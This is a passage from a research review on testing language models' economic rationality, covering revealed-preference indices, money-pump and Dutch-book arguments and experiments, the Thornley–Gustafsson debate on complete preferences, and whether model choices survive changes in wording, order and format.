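This finding needs confirmation. The model violated GARP in 99 of 100 runs without a specialist role, 100 as an economist and 88 as a biotechnology expert, so the roles made violations more severe but not clearly more common. A score as low as 0.127 is also hard to explain by unusual tastes. It requires a cycle in which each alternative bundle would have cost less than 13% of what the model spent, which looks more like the result of a misread price or an error in processing the answers. Wen also gives 0.873 as the average for GPT in the study by Chen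 and colleagues, who reported at least 0.997 in their main condition. Wang, Yao and colleagues assigned roles, including occupations, to four models and found no significant effect on the CCEI. They did not test o1-mini, so both results could be correct, but the evidence that role prompts generally lower CCEI scores is weak.

### Do more capable models score higher?

None of these studies plots a rationality index against a capability score across many models, as Mazeika and colleagues did with the cycle rate. Wang, Yao and colleagues come closest, with a comparison of four models. The two large models did better on risk and kept their scores when the format changed. This is consistent with a link between rationality indices and capability, but the four models come from four developers and ran at different temperatures, and Qwen2.5 7B matched GPT-4o on the social tasks.

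The results on moral questions show no sign of a trend with model size. The seven models that passed include Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters, and much larger ones such as Llama 3 70B and GPT-4. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) examined the effect of model size across 14 models, but it used its own benchmark of many separate elements of economic decision-making, so its results don't show how the CCEI changes with size.

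Two-good budgets are unlikely to settle the question, because models already score at or near the maximum. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.998 on risk in 2023, and both large models reached 1.000 in 2025. A study of current models would need more goods and some unfamiliar wordings to spread the scores out. It should also report how closely each model's spending follows a simple rule, such as dividing the budget equally.

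## Money pumps and Dutch books

The money pump index measures the profit that a trader could have made from a shopper's past purchases. It is based on arguments about a trader who makes offers. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the chooser, that leaves the chooser with what it started with but less money. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the bettor's own probabilities, that together lose money whatever happens. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) explains that both are ways of judging a state of mind by the choices it leads to. Philosophers use them to argue that certain preferences and beliefs are irrational, while language model researchers mostly use them to express inconsistency as a sum of money.

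### Three swaps and two bets

Suppose a chooser prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will always pay 1 coin to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A and 10 coins.

| Offer | Holds afterwards | Coins left |
|---|---|---|
| Swap A for C | C | 9 |
| Swap C for B | B | 8 |
| Swap B for A | A | 7 |

The chooser has A again and is 3 coins poorer. Two more rounds of swaps would leave it with A and one coin. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) uses the same cycle but charges only for the last swap, which is enough for a loss.

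For the Dutch book, suppose a bettor gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.5. A contract that pays 1 if it rains is then worth 0.6 to the bettor, and one that pays 1 if it doesn't rain is worth 0.5. A bookmaker sells the bettor both contracts for 1.1. Exactly one pays out, so the bettor gets 1 back and loses 0.1 whether or not it rains. If the probabilities were 0.4 and 0.5, the bookmaker would buy both contracts from the bettor for 0.9 and collect 1.

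As Rabinowicz points out, the bookmaker in such arguments knows no more than the bettor does. To win money here, the bookmaker needs only the two stated probabilities and the fact that it will either rain or not. A meteorologist could also win money from the bettor, but that would show only that the bettor's forecast was worse.

The bettor must be willing to buy or sell at the stated probability, and to accept the second bet after taking the first. Someone who refuses to bet loses nothing, but their two probabilities still add up to 1.1. Many researchers therefore treat the loss as a measure of inconsistency rather than a prediction that anyone will lose money.

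### From a cycle to a loss

The three swaps above turn a preference cycle into a loss only under four assumptions, each of which can fail: the chooser will pay for what it prefers, takes the offers one at a time, cannot foresee the series of offers, and follows no policy that depends on its past choices.

Forced choices are weak evidence of willingness to pay. A model that picks C over A when forced to choose may not pay anything to swap A for C. It may have a preferential gap between the two and choose by habit, or its preference for C may be too weak to be worth paying for. The trader can lower the price, but a model has no money of its own, so an experimenter must give it some and a reason to keep it.

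Noise can also make a chooser lose money even if its preferences have no cycle. Suppose the trader keeps offering the next swap round the circle for 1 coin, a price too small to affect the chooser's choices. If the chooser refuses, it keeps what it has. The table gives the expected loss over 100 offers for choosers that start with A.

| Chooser | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Always follows the cycle | 100 |
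| Follows the cycle 90% of the time | 90 |
| Tosses a coin for every offer | 50 |
| Ranks A above B above C and follows this ranking 90% of the time | 24 |
| Always follows the ranking | 0 |

The fourth chooser gives up A only once in ten offers, but then it pays to trade C for B and B for A. Each full cycle takes about 12 offers and costs it 3 coins. A model can therefore lose money to a pump without having cyclic preferences, so an experimenter would have to compare its losses with those of a noisy chooser that has a ranking.

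A chooser that looks ahead escapes the simple pump. Suppose it knows all three offers in advance, and a refusal ends the series. Working backwards, it sees that once it holds B, it will pay to get A. Swapping C for B would therefore leave it with A, and because it prefers C to A, it will refuse that swap. Accepting the first offer thus means ending up with C, so it pays 1 coin for C and stops.

However, Gustafsson argues that other pumps work on choosers with foresight. In one such pump, the chooser holds A and can pay 1 coin to keep it for good. If it declines, it can take B for good. If it declines again, it can choose either C or A at no charge. The chooser foresees that it would take C at the last stage, so the middle stage is effectively a choice between B and C, and it would take B. The first stage is therefore a choice between B and A minus a coin, and it pays the coin. It could have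 kept A for nothing by declining twice and then choosing A.

A chooser could also block any pump by adopting a policy, such as never completing a circle. But a chooser with cyclic preferences has to act against them to follow such a policy. In the example, it must at some point refuse a swap it is willing to pay for. Gustafsson holds that the problems with sticking to a plan in this way become clear once defenders of the approach spell out the details.

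Whether these premises hold for language models depends largely on the experimental set-up. If each question is asked in a new conversation, the model responds to each offer separately, without remembering earlier offers or anticipating later ones. In a single long conversation, the same model may detect that the trader is offering A again.

### Thornley's argument

Cyclic preferences are the easiest target for a money pump. The argument that advanced AI will maximize expected utility depends on a broader claim that any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (EJT) checked the theorems cited for this claim and concluded that none supports it.

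| Cited result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | An agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if its preferences meet certain axioms | Any mention of dominated strategies |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain axioms behave like probabilities | Any constraint on preferences |
| Dutch book arguments | A bettor is open to a sure loss if its degrees of belief break the probability axioms | Any constraint on preferences |
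| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated only if it maximizes expected utility under some probabilities | A case for completeness and transitivity, which it assumes |

Gustafsson gives a money pump for each of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. But his pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity assume complete preferences, so his argument depends heavily on his pump for completeness, which EJT argues fails.

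The pump works on an agent with a preferential gap. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg doesn't change that. The agent starts with the egg and the dollar. A trader offers the album in exchange, and the agent may accept, since it doesn't prefer what it has. The trader then offers the egg alone for the album, and the agent may accept for the same reason. If it makes both trades, it ends up with the egg but not the dollar, which is strictly worse than what it started with.

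At both steps, however, the agent could also have refused without acting against any preference. EJT therefore proposes a rule: if the agent has turned down an option, it will not later choose anything it strictly disprefers to that option. Having given up the egg and the dollar, it will not accept the egg alone, so it keeps the album.

He also argues that the rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from them. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. Because it foresaw this choice, it would have turned down X only if at least one of Y and Z was no worse than X. Now suppose the rule excludes Y because Y is worse than X. The agent cannot prefer Y to Z, because then Z would also be worse than X, and it would not have turned down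 X.

The proof requires transitivity, so it does not apply to an agent with cyclic preferences. The agent in the first example turns down A when it swaps A for C. The rule then forbids it to swap C for B, because it likes B less than A, even though it prefers B to C. It avoids the pump by refusing a swap it wants. An agent with incomplete preferences does not have to refuse any swap it wants, so a loss to a pump is much better evidence against cyclic preferences than against incomplete ones.

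Gustafsson has a stronger money pump argument for completeness, which forces the agent's choice at each step. It assumes that whether an option is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, not on what it passed up earlier. EJT replies that the claim about AI needs a different premise, that advanced systems will actually ignore what they passed up. He sees little reason to expect this, since the rule protects an agent without requiring it to act against its preferences.

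John Wentworth had suggested that an agent with gaps should trade only for something it strictly prefers. An agent that follows this rule keeps its egg and dollar in the pump above, but it can miss a free dollar elsewhere. Suppose it starts with the plain egg, and a trader offers to swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg with a dollar. The agent refuses the first swap because it doesn't strictly prefer the album to the egg, so it never gets the dollar.

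### Replies to Thornley

The commenter habryka objected that the title misleadingly denies that there are coherence theorems, when such theorems plainly exist and bear on how consistent agents behave. EJT answered that people can use the term as they like, but no theorem states the claim that the argument about AI requires. EJT seems right about this, but habryka's other objection is more substantial. Habryka finds completeness reasonable and asked for a concrete, sensible case of a highly capable and useful system without it. Another commenter suggested a system that would need too many resources to work out preferences over every trade, one that learns the incomplete values of humans, and one that does nothing in unfamiliar situations.

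Charlie Steiner raised a problem that matters more for measurement, which is that an agent with gaps in its preferences can look just like an agent with complete preferences if it remembers its choices and sticks to them. A commenter in the thread partly agreed. Once the agent has chosen A over B, it must act as if it prefers A to a slightly worse version of B, but it may still have no preference between A and a slightly better version of B. Its preferences would look complete after a wide enough variety of choices, though that might take very long or never happen.

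Another commenter, Lucius, went further and held that decision theory is only about behaviour, so there is no gap. EJT replied with an agent that pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If its preferences are over flavours, it is wasting money and may change its behaviour, but if they are over sequences of trades, it may be getting exactly what it wants. Anyone who uses the argument to predict behaviour must therefore specify what the agent's preferences are over. Experimenters have to make the same decision about how to describe the options before they count cycles.

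One objection led EJT to amend the rule. Suppose an agent turns down a gamble X for a better gamble Y, and Y has a bad outcome. A trader then offers a slightly worse version of X that is still better than what the agent now has. The original rule forbids this sensible trade. EJT agreed and limited the rule to cases where the agent has learned nothing new about the outcomes since turning down X.

The rule also requires memory, and it protects only agents that can refuse offers. A commenter gave the example of a sheep, which can't turn down a wolf's offer to eat it. According to *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II*, Stuart Armstrong showed that immunity to a generalized money pump is necessary and sufficient for the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms apart from continuity. Those axioms include completeness, so his result and Thornley's can both hold only if Armstrong's set-up excludes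 agents that follow a rule about past choices.

Simon Goldstein's *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* claims that any system that works by predicting the next word must have intransitive preferences and give probabilities that a bookmaker can exploit. Even if he is right, this doesn't determine how large the losses must be, and measured losses vary greatly with the model and the questions.

### Dutch books against fifteen models

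In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) gave models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked about the next day's return. They scaled the returns by their standard deviation and divided the possible values into four ranges, with edges at −1, 0 and 1. These ranges combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones. The models gave a probability for each event in a separate session.

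If the 14 answers fit no probability distribution, someone can make a Dutch book from them. To find the best one, Andrews and Sarkar used a linear program, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints. Let *p*ᵢ be the stated probability of event *i*, and *b*ᵢ the amount staked on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. Let *M*ᵢⱼ be 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 otherwise. The guaranteed profit is

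max over *b* of min over *j* of Σᵢ *b*ᵢ (*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ), where Σᵢ |*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1

The inner part is the bookmaker's profit in the worst outcome, and the bookmaker picks the stakes that make it as large as possible. The limit on total stakes keeps the profit finite. In the weather example, the bookmaker would put half a unit on each contract and make 0.05.

This number is also the smallest amount such that changing each stated probability by at most that much can make them all fit a distribution. In the weather forecast, changing 0.6 to 0.55 and 0.5 to 0.45 does this, and each change is 0.05.

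In one particularly bad case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a stock return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but they fall short by 0.0334. With a third of a unit on each of the three bets, the bookmaker makes 0.0111 whatever the stock does.

The main model in the study was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Over 100 stock-days (each a single stock on a particular date), its answers allowed a mean profit of 0.21% of the stake. The profit was at least 0.1% on 48 stock-days, at least 0.5% on 15 and at least 1% on 6. Rounding could account for a profit of no more than 0.005%. Random variation between runs wasn't the main cause either, since 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs. In cycle rates, by contrast, much of the apparent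 disorder can be noise.

A mean of 0.0021 is about a fifth of a percentage point of adjustment per probability. The other 14 models did worse, and Mistral Small 3.2 did worst, with a mean of 0.1994, or about 20 percentage points. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores (the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, 1 or 0) ranging from 0.197 to 0.216. Models with lower Dutch-book profits also tended to forecast better, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

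That correlation is with accuracy on one forecasting task, not with general capability. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest profit in the sample, which included the much newer Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This may be partly because each model ran at its provider's default reasoning setting. The result doesn't fit a simple rule that stronger models allow less profit from a Dutch book.

The profit also depends on which events the experimenter asks about. Adding events never lowers it, because the bookmaker can ignore the new ones. Adding questions about two stocks jointly raised GPT-OSS-120B's average profit by 0.0024. When Andrews and Sarkar kept the number of events fixed but chose ones with tighter logical links, the profit rose by about 0.001 for pairs of stocks and 0.002 for pairs of days. Two models can therefore be compared only on the same set of events.

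The method can score forecasts before the outcome is known, so the team could also ask about returns two, five and ten years ahead, which gave mean profits of 0.007 to 0.008. However, the score does not measure accuracy. A forecaster who was certain that every stock would rise by exactly 150% would score a perfect 0.

### Separate conversations and shared ones

When one query included all 14 events, the Dutch-book profit against GPT-OSS-120B fell almost to zero. The model can evidently give consistent probabilities when it estimates them together.

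Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same contrast with questions about future events, such as whether a Spider-Man film would score at least 95% on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. They looked for three kinds of Dutch book:

- **Extensionality:** two wordings of the same event should get the same probability. If they don't, the trader buys at the lower price and sells at the higher one.
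- **Monotonicity:** an event can't be more likely than a broader event that includes it. Suppose a model gives 0.3 to a score of at least 95% and 0.2 to a score of at least 90%. The trader sells it the first contract and buys the second from it, and gains at least 0.1.
- **Normalization:** the probabilities of outcomes that exclude each other and cover every case should add up to 1, unlike the 0.6 and 0.5 for rain and no rain.

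They tried ten scenarios of each kind on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen2.5 32B. When each question was asked in a separate chat, more than half the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and kind. When the questions were asked in a single dialogue, only 3 of 30 scenarios did for Gemini and 1 of 30 for Gemma. The difference between Gemini and Gemma could easily be chance, but the drop from separate chats to a single dialogue is too large to attribute to chance. Every scenario that allows a Dutch book counts equally, whether the mismatch is tiny or huge.

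Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting representation shared across conversations. That fits the results, but a model that has just answered 0.6 for rain can get 0.4 for no rain by subtraction, whatever it would have answered if asked about no rain separately. A shared dialogue tests whether a model can keep its answers consistent with each other, while separate chats test whether its estimates were consistent to begin with. A trader who can open many conversations with the same model can exploit inconsistencies between them even if the model is never inconsistent within one.

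### Low profits from confident answers

A low Dutch-book profit can also come from a model that is highly confident in every answer. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) measured profits on four small models, three from the Qwen2.5 family and SmolLM3 3B, using questions that involved negations, paraphrases, conjunctions and chains such as "X is higher than Y, Y is higher than Z". Before collecting the data, Dragonevskiy decided to consider the problem negligible if the median profit was below 0.05, and it was below 0.05 for every model.

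| Model | Median profit, same format | Mean profit between two formats |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.024 | 0.151 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.000 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0001 | 0.064 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.019 | 0.070 |

The middle column may not show that larger Qwen models are more consistent, although it appears to. A model that gave probability 1 to every statement without a "not" in it would pass on paraphrases (1 and 1), conjunctions (1, 1 and 1) and chains. Only negations could reveal an inconsistency, and the median over all the questions would hide their results.

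Dragonevskiy checked for this by measuring how far the probability *p* in each answer was from 0.5. The measure is 1 − *H*(*p*)/*H*(0.5), where *H* is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. It is 0 when *p* is 0.5, about 0.53 when *p* is 0.9, and 1 at complete certainty. The 1.5B model mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The 7B model scored close to 1 almost everywhere, including on questions where it had no basis for certainty. He concludes that the apparent gain with scale comes at least partly from models becoming "more confidently degenerate".

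SmolLM3 did not follow this pattern. It was much more confident about real places and people than about fictional ones, as a sensible forecaster would be. The problem may come from how the Qwen models were trained rather than from their scale. This is one author's work on four small models, and the confidence check was done after the main results, so it needs repeating on larger models. The check takes little work, and a Dutch-book score is hard to interpret without it.

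The right-hand column gives the profit per unit staked when the same statement is posed as a yes/no question in Russian and as a true/false question in English. This profit is half the gap between the two probabilities, so 0.064 for the 7B model means an average gap of about 13 percentage points. The 7B model failed mostly on comparisons of mountains and rivers, and was almost perfectly consistent on capital cities.

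Dragonevskiy also proves that training on human text can produce such gaps. Suppose half of a model's training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it. One style of question points to the first author with probability 0.6, and another style points to the second with probability 0.6. A model that predicts this text perfectly gives the claim a probability of 0.6 in the first style and 0.4 in the second, so a trader can buy a bet on the claim at 0.4 and sell it at 0.6. More data would not close the gap, because the prediction is already perfect. The proof covers only models trained just to predict text, so it does not cover chat models, which developers train further.

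Training a model directly against a bookmaker can make it harder to exploit, but it can also make its answers uninformative. When he penalized the 1.5B model for the profits it allowed, the median profit on negations fell from 0.237 to 0.003. In two of the four runs, however, the profit fell because the model answered 0.5 to everything or gave extreme answers that agreed with each other but not with the facts. Adding a penalty for inaccurate probabilities largely solved this problem, and eight of ten runs stayed informative.

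### Trading with a model that remembers

All the profits above are hypothetical. A researcher collects a model's answers, usually from separate sessions, and calculates what a trader could have earned from them. Andrews and Sarkar say that nobody can trade on their models' forecasts and that the profits measure inconsistency, not financial return. No model lost anything or had the chance to detect a pattern and refuse to trade.

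Most work on preferences has also stopped short of testing whether a model can be money-pumped. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) warns that if a model's choices contain a cycle, someone could use a money pump to extract wealth from the person it acts for. The study reads preferences directly from the scores a model computes for its possible answers, so it needs no trades. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) goes further. The study had a model choose between pairs of resources in a made-up problem, looked for cycles, and then asked the model whether it wanted to change its preferences to remove a particular one. This tests whether a model objects to a cycle when someone points it out, but not whether it would pay to make the trades that form one.

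The work that sounds closest is *Dutch books and money pumps*, a 2025 paper by Alina Chadwick, Anson Kahng and Jens Kipper. Andrews cites it for the finding that inconsistent probabilities and intransitive preferences make language models directly exploitable through Dutch books and money pumps. He describes the paper as constructing these, which a researcher can do from stated answers alone, but he doesn't say whether any model made the trades one after another.

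Few experiments, if any, therefore seem to have run a money pump on a model that remembers its earlier trades. One could use the setup from *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), a study of market bubbles that put language models in a simulated market where each could carry written notes from one period to the next and software enforced their budgets. An experimenter would find a cycle in a model's choices, give the model one of the options and some money it can use, and offer the swaps in order.

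Running the swaps both in one conversation and in separate ones would show how well memory protects the model from losses. Announcing the offers in advance in some runs would test foresight. If a model with a measured preference cycle lost 90 coins in 100 offers without memory and 3 with it, its preferences would be equally cyclic in both cases, but with memory the cycle would matter much less to anyone relying on the model in long tasks.

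## Whether choices survive changes of wording and format

A trader can profit from a model that gives a claim different probabilities in Russian and English, even if its answers within each language are consistent with each other. Such a model fails invariance, which requires the same answer when only irrelevant features of the question change. The studies below vary six kinds of feature.

| Feature | Example of a change |
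|---|---|
| Order | The car comes before the money, then after it |
| Labels | "A" and "B" become "Red" and "Blue" |
| Phrasing | "Which option do you prefer?" becomes "Which of these choices would you select?" |
| Language | The question appears in Arabic instead of English |
| Response format | The model may also answer "equal" or "it depends" |
| Stating or acting | The model makes a concrete decision instead of naming what it prefers |

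A simple invariance score is how often a model picks the same option before and after a change in wording or format. Randomness in the model's answers also lowers this score. A model that picks one of two options 80% of the time under every wording will give matching answers to two questions only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The wording matters only if agreement across wordings is lower than agreement between repeats of the same wording.

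### A model that answers "A" in both orders

Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it would prefer $3,000 or a car. It answered "A" whichever option was listed first. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car in both. They conclude that always picking "A" is how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick "B" when its preference between two options was close.

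The table compares GPT-4o's behaviour on the $3,000 question with that of two other choosers.

| Chooser | Picks the money when it comes first | Picks the money when it comes second | Average of the two orders | Same option in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "A" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the money | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

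Mazeika and colleagues use the average, which treats the first chooser as indifferent. Indifference is compatible with complete and transitive preferences. A critic can object that averaging hides the failure of invariance, since the same answers get the lowest possible invariance score in the last column.

Mazeika and colleagues support their reading by showing that averaging over both orders makes utility functions predict held-out choices much better across a wide range of models. This is good evidence that the order effect is separate from the models' ranking of the outcomes. It is weaker evidence of indifference, because averaging should improve the fit under other explanations too. Without averaging, each "A" counts as a preference for whichever option came first, and no ranking of the outcomes can predict that.

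Another explanation is a real preference hidden by a strong position bias. Suppose a model would pick the money 73% of the time if position had no effect (log-odds of 1), and that coming first adds 5 to an option's log-odds. The model then answers "A" 99.8% of the time when the money comes first and 98.2% of the time when the car does. The average probability of picking the money is 50.8%, which looks like indifference. Averaging the log-odds recovers the preference, since (6 − 4)/2 = 1, but in 20 sampled answers the model would usually say "A" every time, and the preference could not be recovered from those answers.

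Slightly improving the option the model does not pick would help decide between these explanations. If the model picks the car when it is listed first, the experimenter can raise the $3,000 to $3,100. An indifferent model that prefers more money should now pick the money in both orders. A model with a preferential gap or a strong position bias could keep answering "A". The sums that Mazeika and colleagues tried are too far from $3,000 to distinguish these cases, because a large enough change would also overcome a gap or a bias.

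Adding a neutral option would provide a second check. If the model chooses "equally good" on the pairs where it previously answered "A" twice, and rarely on other pairs, indifference becomes the more likely explanation. If it chooses "equally good" on nearly every pair, this provides little information about those pairs in particular.

### Six diagnostics on investment portfolios

The July 2026 paper *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, by the economists Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster, separates the content of a choice from its presentation. Twelve models, all answering without reasoning, chose between investment portfolios. Each question gave the portfolios' expected returns and standard deviations (a measure of risk), and the model replied with one letter. The table lists the six diagnostics.

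| Diagnostic | What a perfect score of 1 requires | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | All probability goes to the letters on offer | 0.758–1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios get equal probability | 0.000–0.836 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and lower risk is the likelier choice | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | If X beats Y and Y beats Z, X beats Z | 0.857–1.000 |
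| Continuity | As a portfolio gradually improves from worse to better than another, the model passes through a 50/50 split | 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a third portfolio worse than both leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.122–0.920 |

"Completeness" here means following the answer format, so a high score does not rule out preferential gaps. The transitivity score covers only sets of three options where the model chooses A over B and B over C, so choosing by coin flip would score 0.5 on average.

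Buchanan and Foster conclude that models' choices respect the economic content of a menu but are also affected by its irrelevant features. The contrast is real, but their method makes it look sharper. They cancel out position bias before testing transitivity, so a model can score well on transitivity even if its raw answers depend on the order of the options. Wang and colleagues counted preference cycles without that correction, and position bias contributed to the cycles they found.

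The reflexivity score is also harsh. Nine of the 12 models scored below 0.1, but someone who always takes the first of two identical portfolios loses nothing by it. A more useful question is how often position decides between portfolios that differ. For the seven open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster counted how often the same letter was the likelier answer in both orders:

- **One portfolio clearly better:** 0% of pairs
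- **Higher return but higher risk:** 14%
- **Equal value by the fitted utility function:** 42%

Buchanan and Foster write in their main text that models show position bias only when portfolios are exactly the same, and that the bias therefore has no economic consequence. The 14% figure in their appendix contradicts this. Position matters most where values are close, which is consistent with models being indifferent between the options, but a constant position bias would also produce this pattern.

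### Comparing models by how far their odds shift

The score for irrelevant alternatives depends on decisiveness. If *D* is the change in the log-odds between two portfolios after a third appears, the score is

2 / (1 + exp(|*D*|))

A threefold change in the odds gives a score of 0.5. A decisive model turns small differences in value into large differences in log-odds, so the same disturbance in value lowers its score more. Gemma 4 31B had the lowest score, 0.122, and Llama 3.1 8B had the highest, 0.920. But one extra percentage point of expected return moved Gemma's log-odds by about 1.48 and Llama's by only 0.039. Dividing each model's typical shift in log-odds by its own figure gives a disturbance worth about 1.8 percentage points of return for Gemma and 4.2 for Llama, so Gemma is the more stable of the two by this measure.

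This is a rough calculation from averages, but it shows why a raw score could make a more decisive model look less invariant. Buchanan and Foster's own experiment is consistent with this. They trained three otherwise identical versions of Llama 3.1 8B to respond to value differences with increasing strength, and the score fell from 0.95 to 0.50 as the strength rose fourfold.

### New phrasings, languages and labels

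Buchanan and Foster also tested the open-weight models with three phrasings. Every model still preferred the clearly better portfolio under all three, but attitudes to risk were less stable in some models. The estimated risk aversion of Llama 3.1 8B fell by 98% when a compact layout replaced full sentences, while Gemma 4's hardly changed. Someone who delegated investment decisions to the Llama model would get cautious or nearly risk-neutral choices depending on the layout.

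Four small models showed more position bias when told to explain their reasoning before answering. In Llama 3.1 8B, the odds favouring the first option rose from about 1.2:1 to about 14:1. The reasoning models that Wang and colleagues tested had less position bias than the other models they tested, so built-in reasoning may affect position bias differently from an instruction to explain an answer.

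Mazeika and colleagues report more stability. They translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question and replaced "A" and "B" with other labels. The resulting utilities correlated highly with the originals, though they report these checks only for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

Utilities can be highly correlated across two wordings even when many choices change. If the two sets of utilities follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*, the share of pairs that change order is arccos(*r*)/π, or about 10% at *r* = 0.95. Most of those pairs will be close in value, so a list with many widely separated outcomes can look very stable while close decisions keep changing.

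### Asking for the same value in two ways

Some software uses a language model to estimate what a person would pay for something and then acts on the estimate. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (August 2026), Ford, Bahk and colleagues tested whether two ways of asking for such estimates give the same values. They gave six models a description of a traveller's or tenant's preferences. In one question, they asked for the most the person would pay for an item. In the other, they named two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

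Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $300 for one hotel, which costs $200, and up to $250 for another, which costs $180. The first is worth $100 more to the traveller than it costs and the second $70 more, so the second would have to be $30 cheaper to be equally attractive. If we instead ask what change in the second hotel's price would make the two equally attractive, and the model answers that it could rise by $10, the two methods differ by $40 and lead to different recommendations. This arithmetic assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the traveller at any of these prices.

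The team asked 300 questions about flights, apartments and hotels, 15 times each, and compared the two methods on 48 pairs. Depending on the model, the methods differed significantly on 42% to 88% of pairs and clearly favoured opposite options on 2% to 12.5%. The best single set of values still missed the average answers by 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotels. The hotel questions had a different structure, which may explain the larger errors.

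The number of significant differences is a poor way to rank the models. Qwen 3.6 27B had the fewest but also the worst fit on hotels, at 45%. It probably had so few because its answers varied more between runs, which makes any given disagreement harder to detect. GPT-5.5 differed significantly on 83% of pairs, but its error on hotels was 19%.

The result concerns estimates of someone else's preferences, and Ford and colleagues had no human answers to show which method was closer to the truth. They also used only one wording for each kind of question. The second kind asks for a positive or negative amount, so a model that mixed up the signs would seem inconsistent even if it didn't hold two conflicting values. Rewording that question could show how much of the disagreement comes from misreading it.

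### From stating a preference to acting on it

The change from a general question to a concrete decision is harder to assess because several things change at once. Mahajan and colleagues found that the stated and revealed value rankings of Llama 3.1 405B had a correlation of about 0.2 when both the general questions and the 3,000 dilemmas forced a choice. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the general questions, but not the dilemmas, allowed "equal" or "it depends".

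Part of the reason is that the team dropped neutral answers before ranking the values, which left the firmer preferences. But models gave neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of the general questions, and some did so in nearly every dilemma when the format allowed it. The near-zero correlations when both settings allowed neutral answers may therefore reflect a shortage of usable answers more than a conflict between stated values and choices. The team also put each model's stated ranking into its instructions and told the model to follow it. This did not reliably make the choices match the ranking, and it made the match worse for the Claude models.

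A model's answer to a dilemma is only a written choice. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested whether five models' preferences predict their behavior when they are not told to act on those preferences. According to a summary in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), the models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, but the preferences had mixed or no effects on task performance.

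*Do LLMs Have Desires?*, an online post about work with Yujun Zhou, reports a sharper split between models' stated preferences and their behaviour. Models changed the quality of their output when a prompt urged more effort, assigned a role or suggested that the task was harmful, but not when better work would bring about an outcome they had said they preferred. The post argues that paired choices are therefore no evidence of values that motivate behaviour. That conclusion is reasonable for effort on a task, but it may not extend to advice, where Slama and colleagues did find a link between preferences and behaviour. Models might also have learned to treat outcomes promised in a prompt as fiction.

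A match between what a model says and what it does may not be specific to that model. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better (a score of 0.35) than its own answers did (0.24). Asking about capable AI agents in general worked as well as asking about the model itself. A stronger model's behaviour could therefore match its stated preferences more closely because the model is better at predicting how AI systems usually behave. Studies of the gap between stated and revealed preferences need to check whether other models' answers predict the behaviour equally well before they treat a close match as self-knowledge.

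### Changes that carry information

A changed answer counts against a model only if the change to the question was irrelevant to the choice, and some changes are relevant. Translating a question about which of two dishes to cook into Korean suggests something about who will eat them. But translation gives no reason to change an answer about whether a child's life matters more than a sum of money. Similarly, a traveller can infer from a third, worse hotel at the same price that the first two are good value, but a third portfolio adds no useful information if the question already states every return and risk.

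Wang and colleagues found that models prefer tasks with well-written prompts. Rewriting a clumsy request could therefore change which task a model picks, even though the work is the same. That would be a failure of invariance if the options are the tasks themselves. It would be harder to call it a failure if clear writing indicates that the user knows what they want, because the task may then be easier to do well.

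Even the order of the options can be informative, since people often mention the one they favour first. An experimenter can prevent this by telling the model that a coin toss decided the order. If GPT-4o still answered "A" to both versions of the question about the car, the order could no longer be a reason for its choice, though it could still be answering "A" out of habit because it is indifferent between the options.

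## The share of errors that comes from variance

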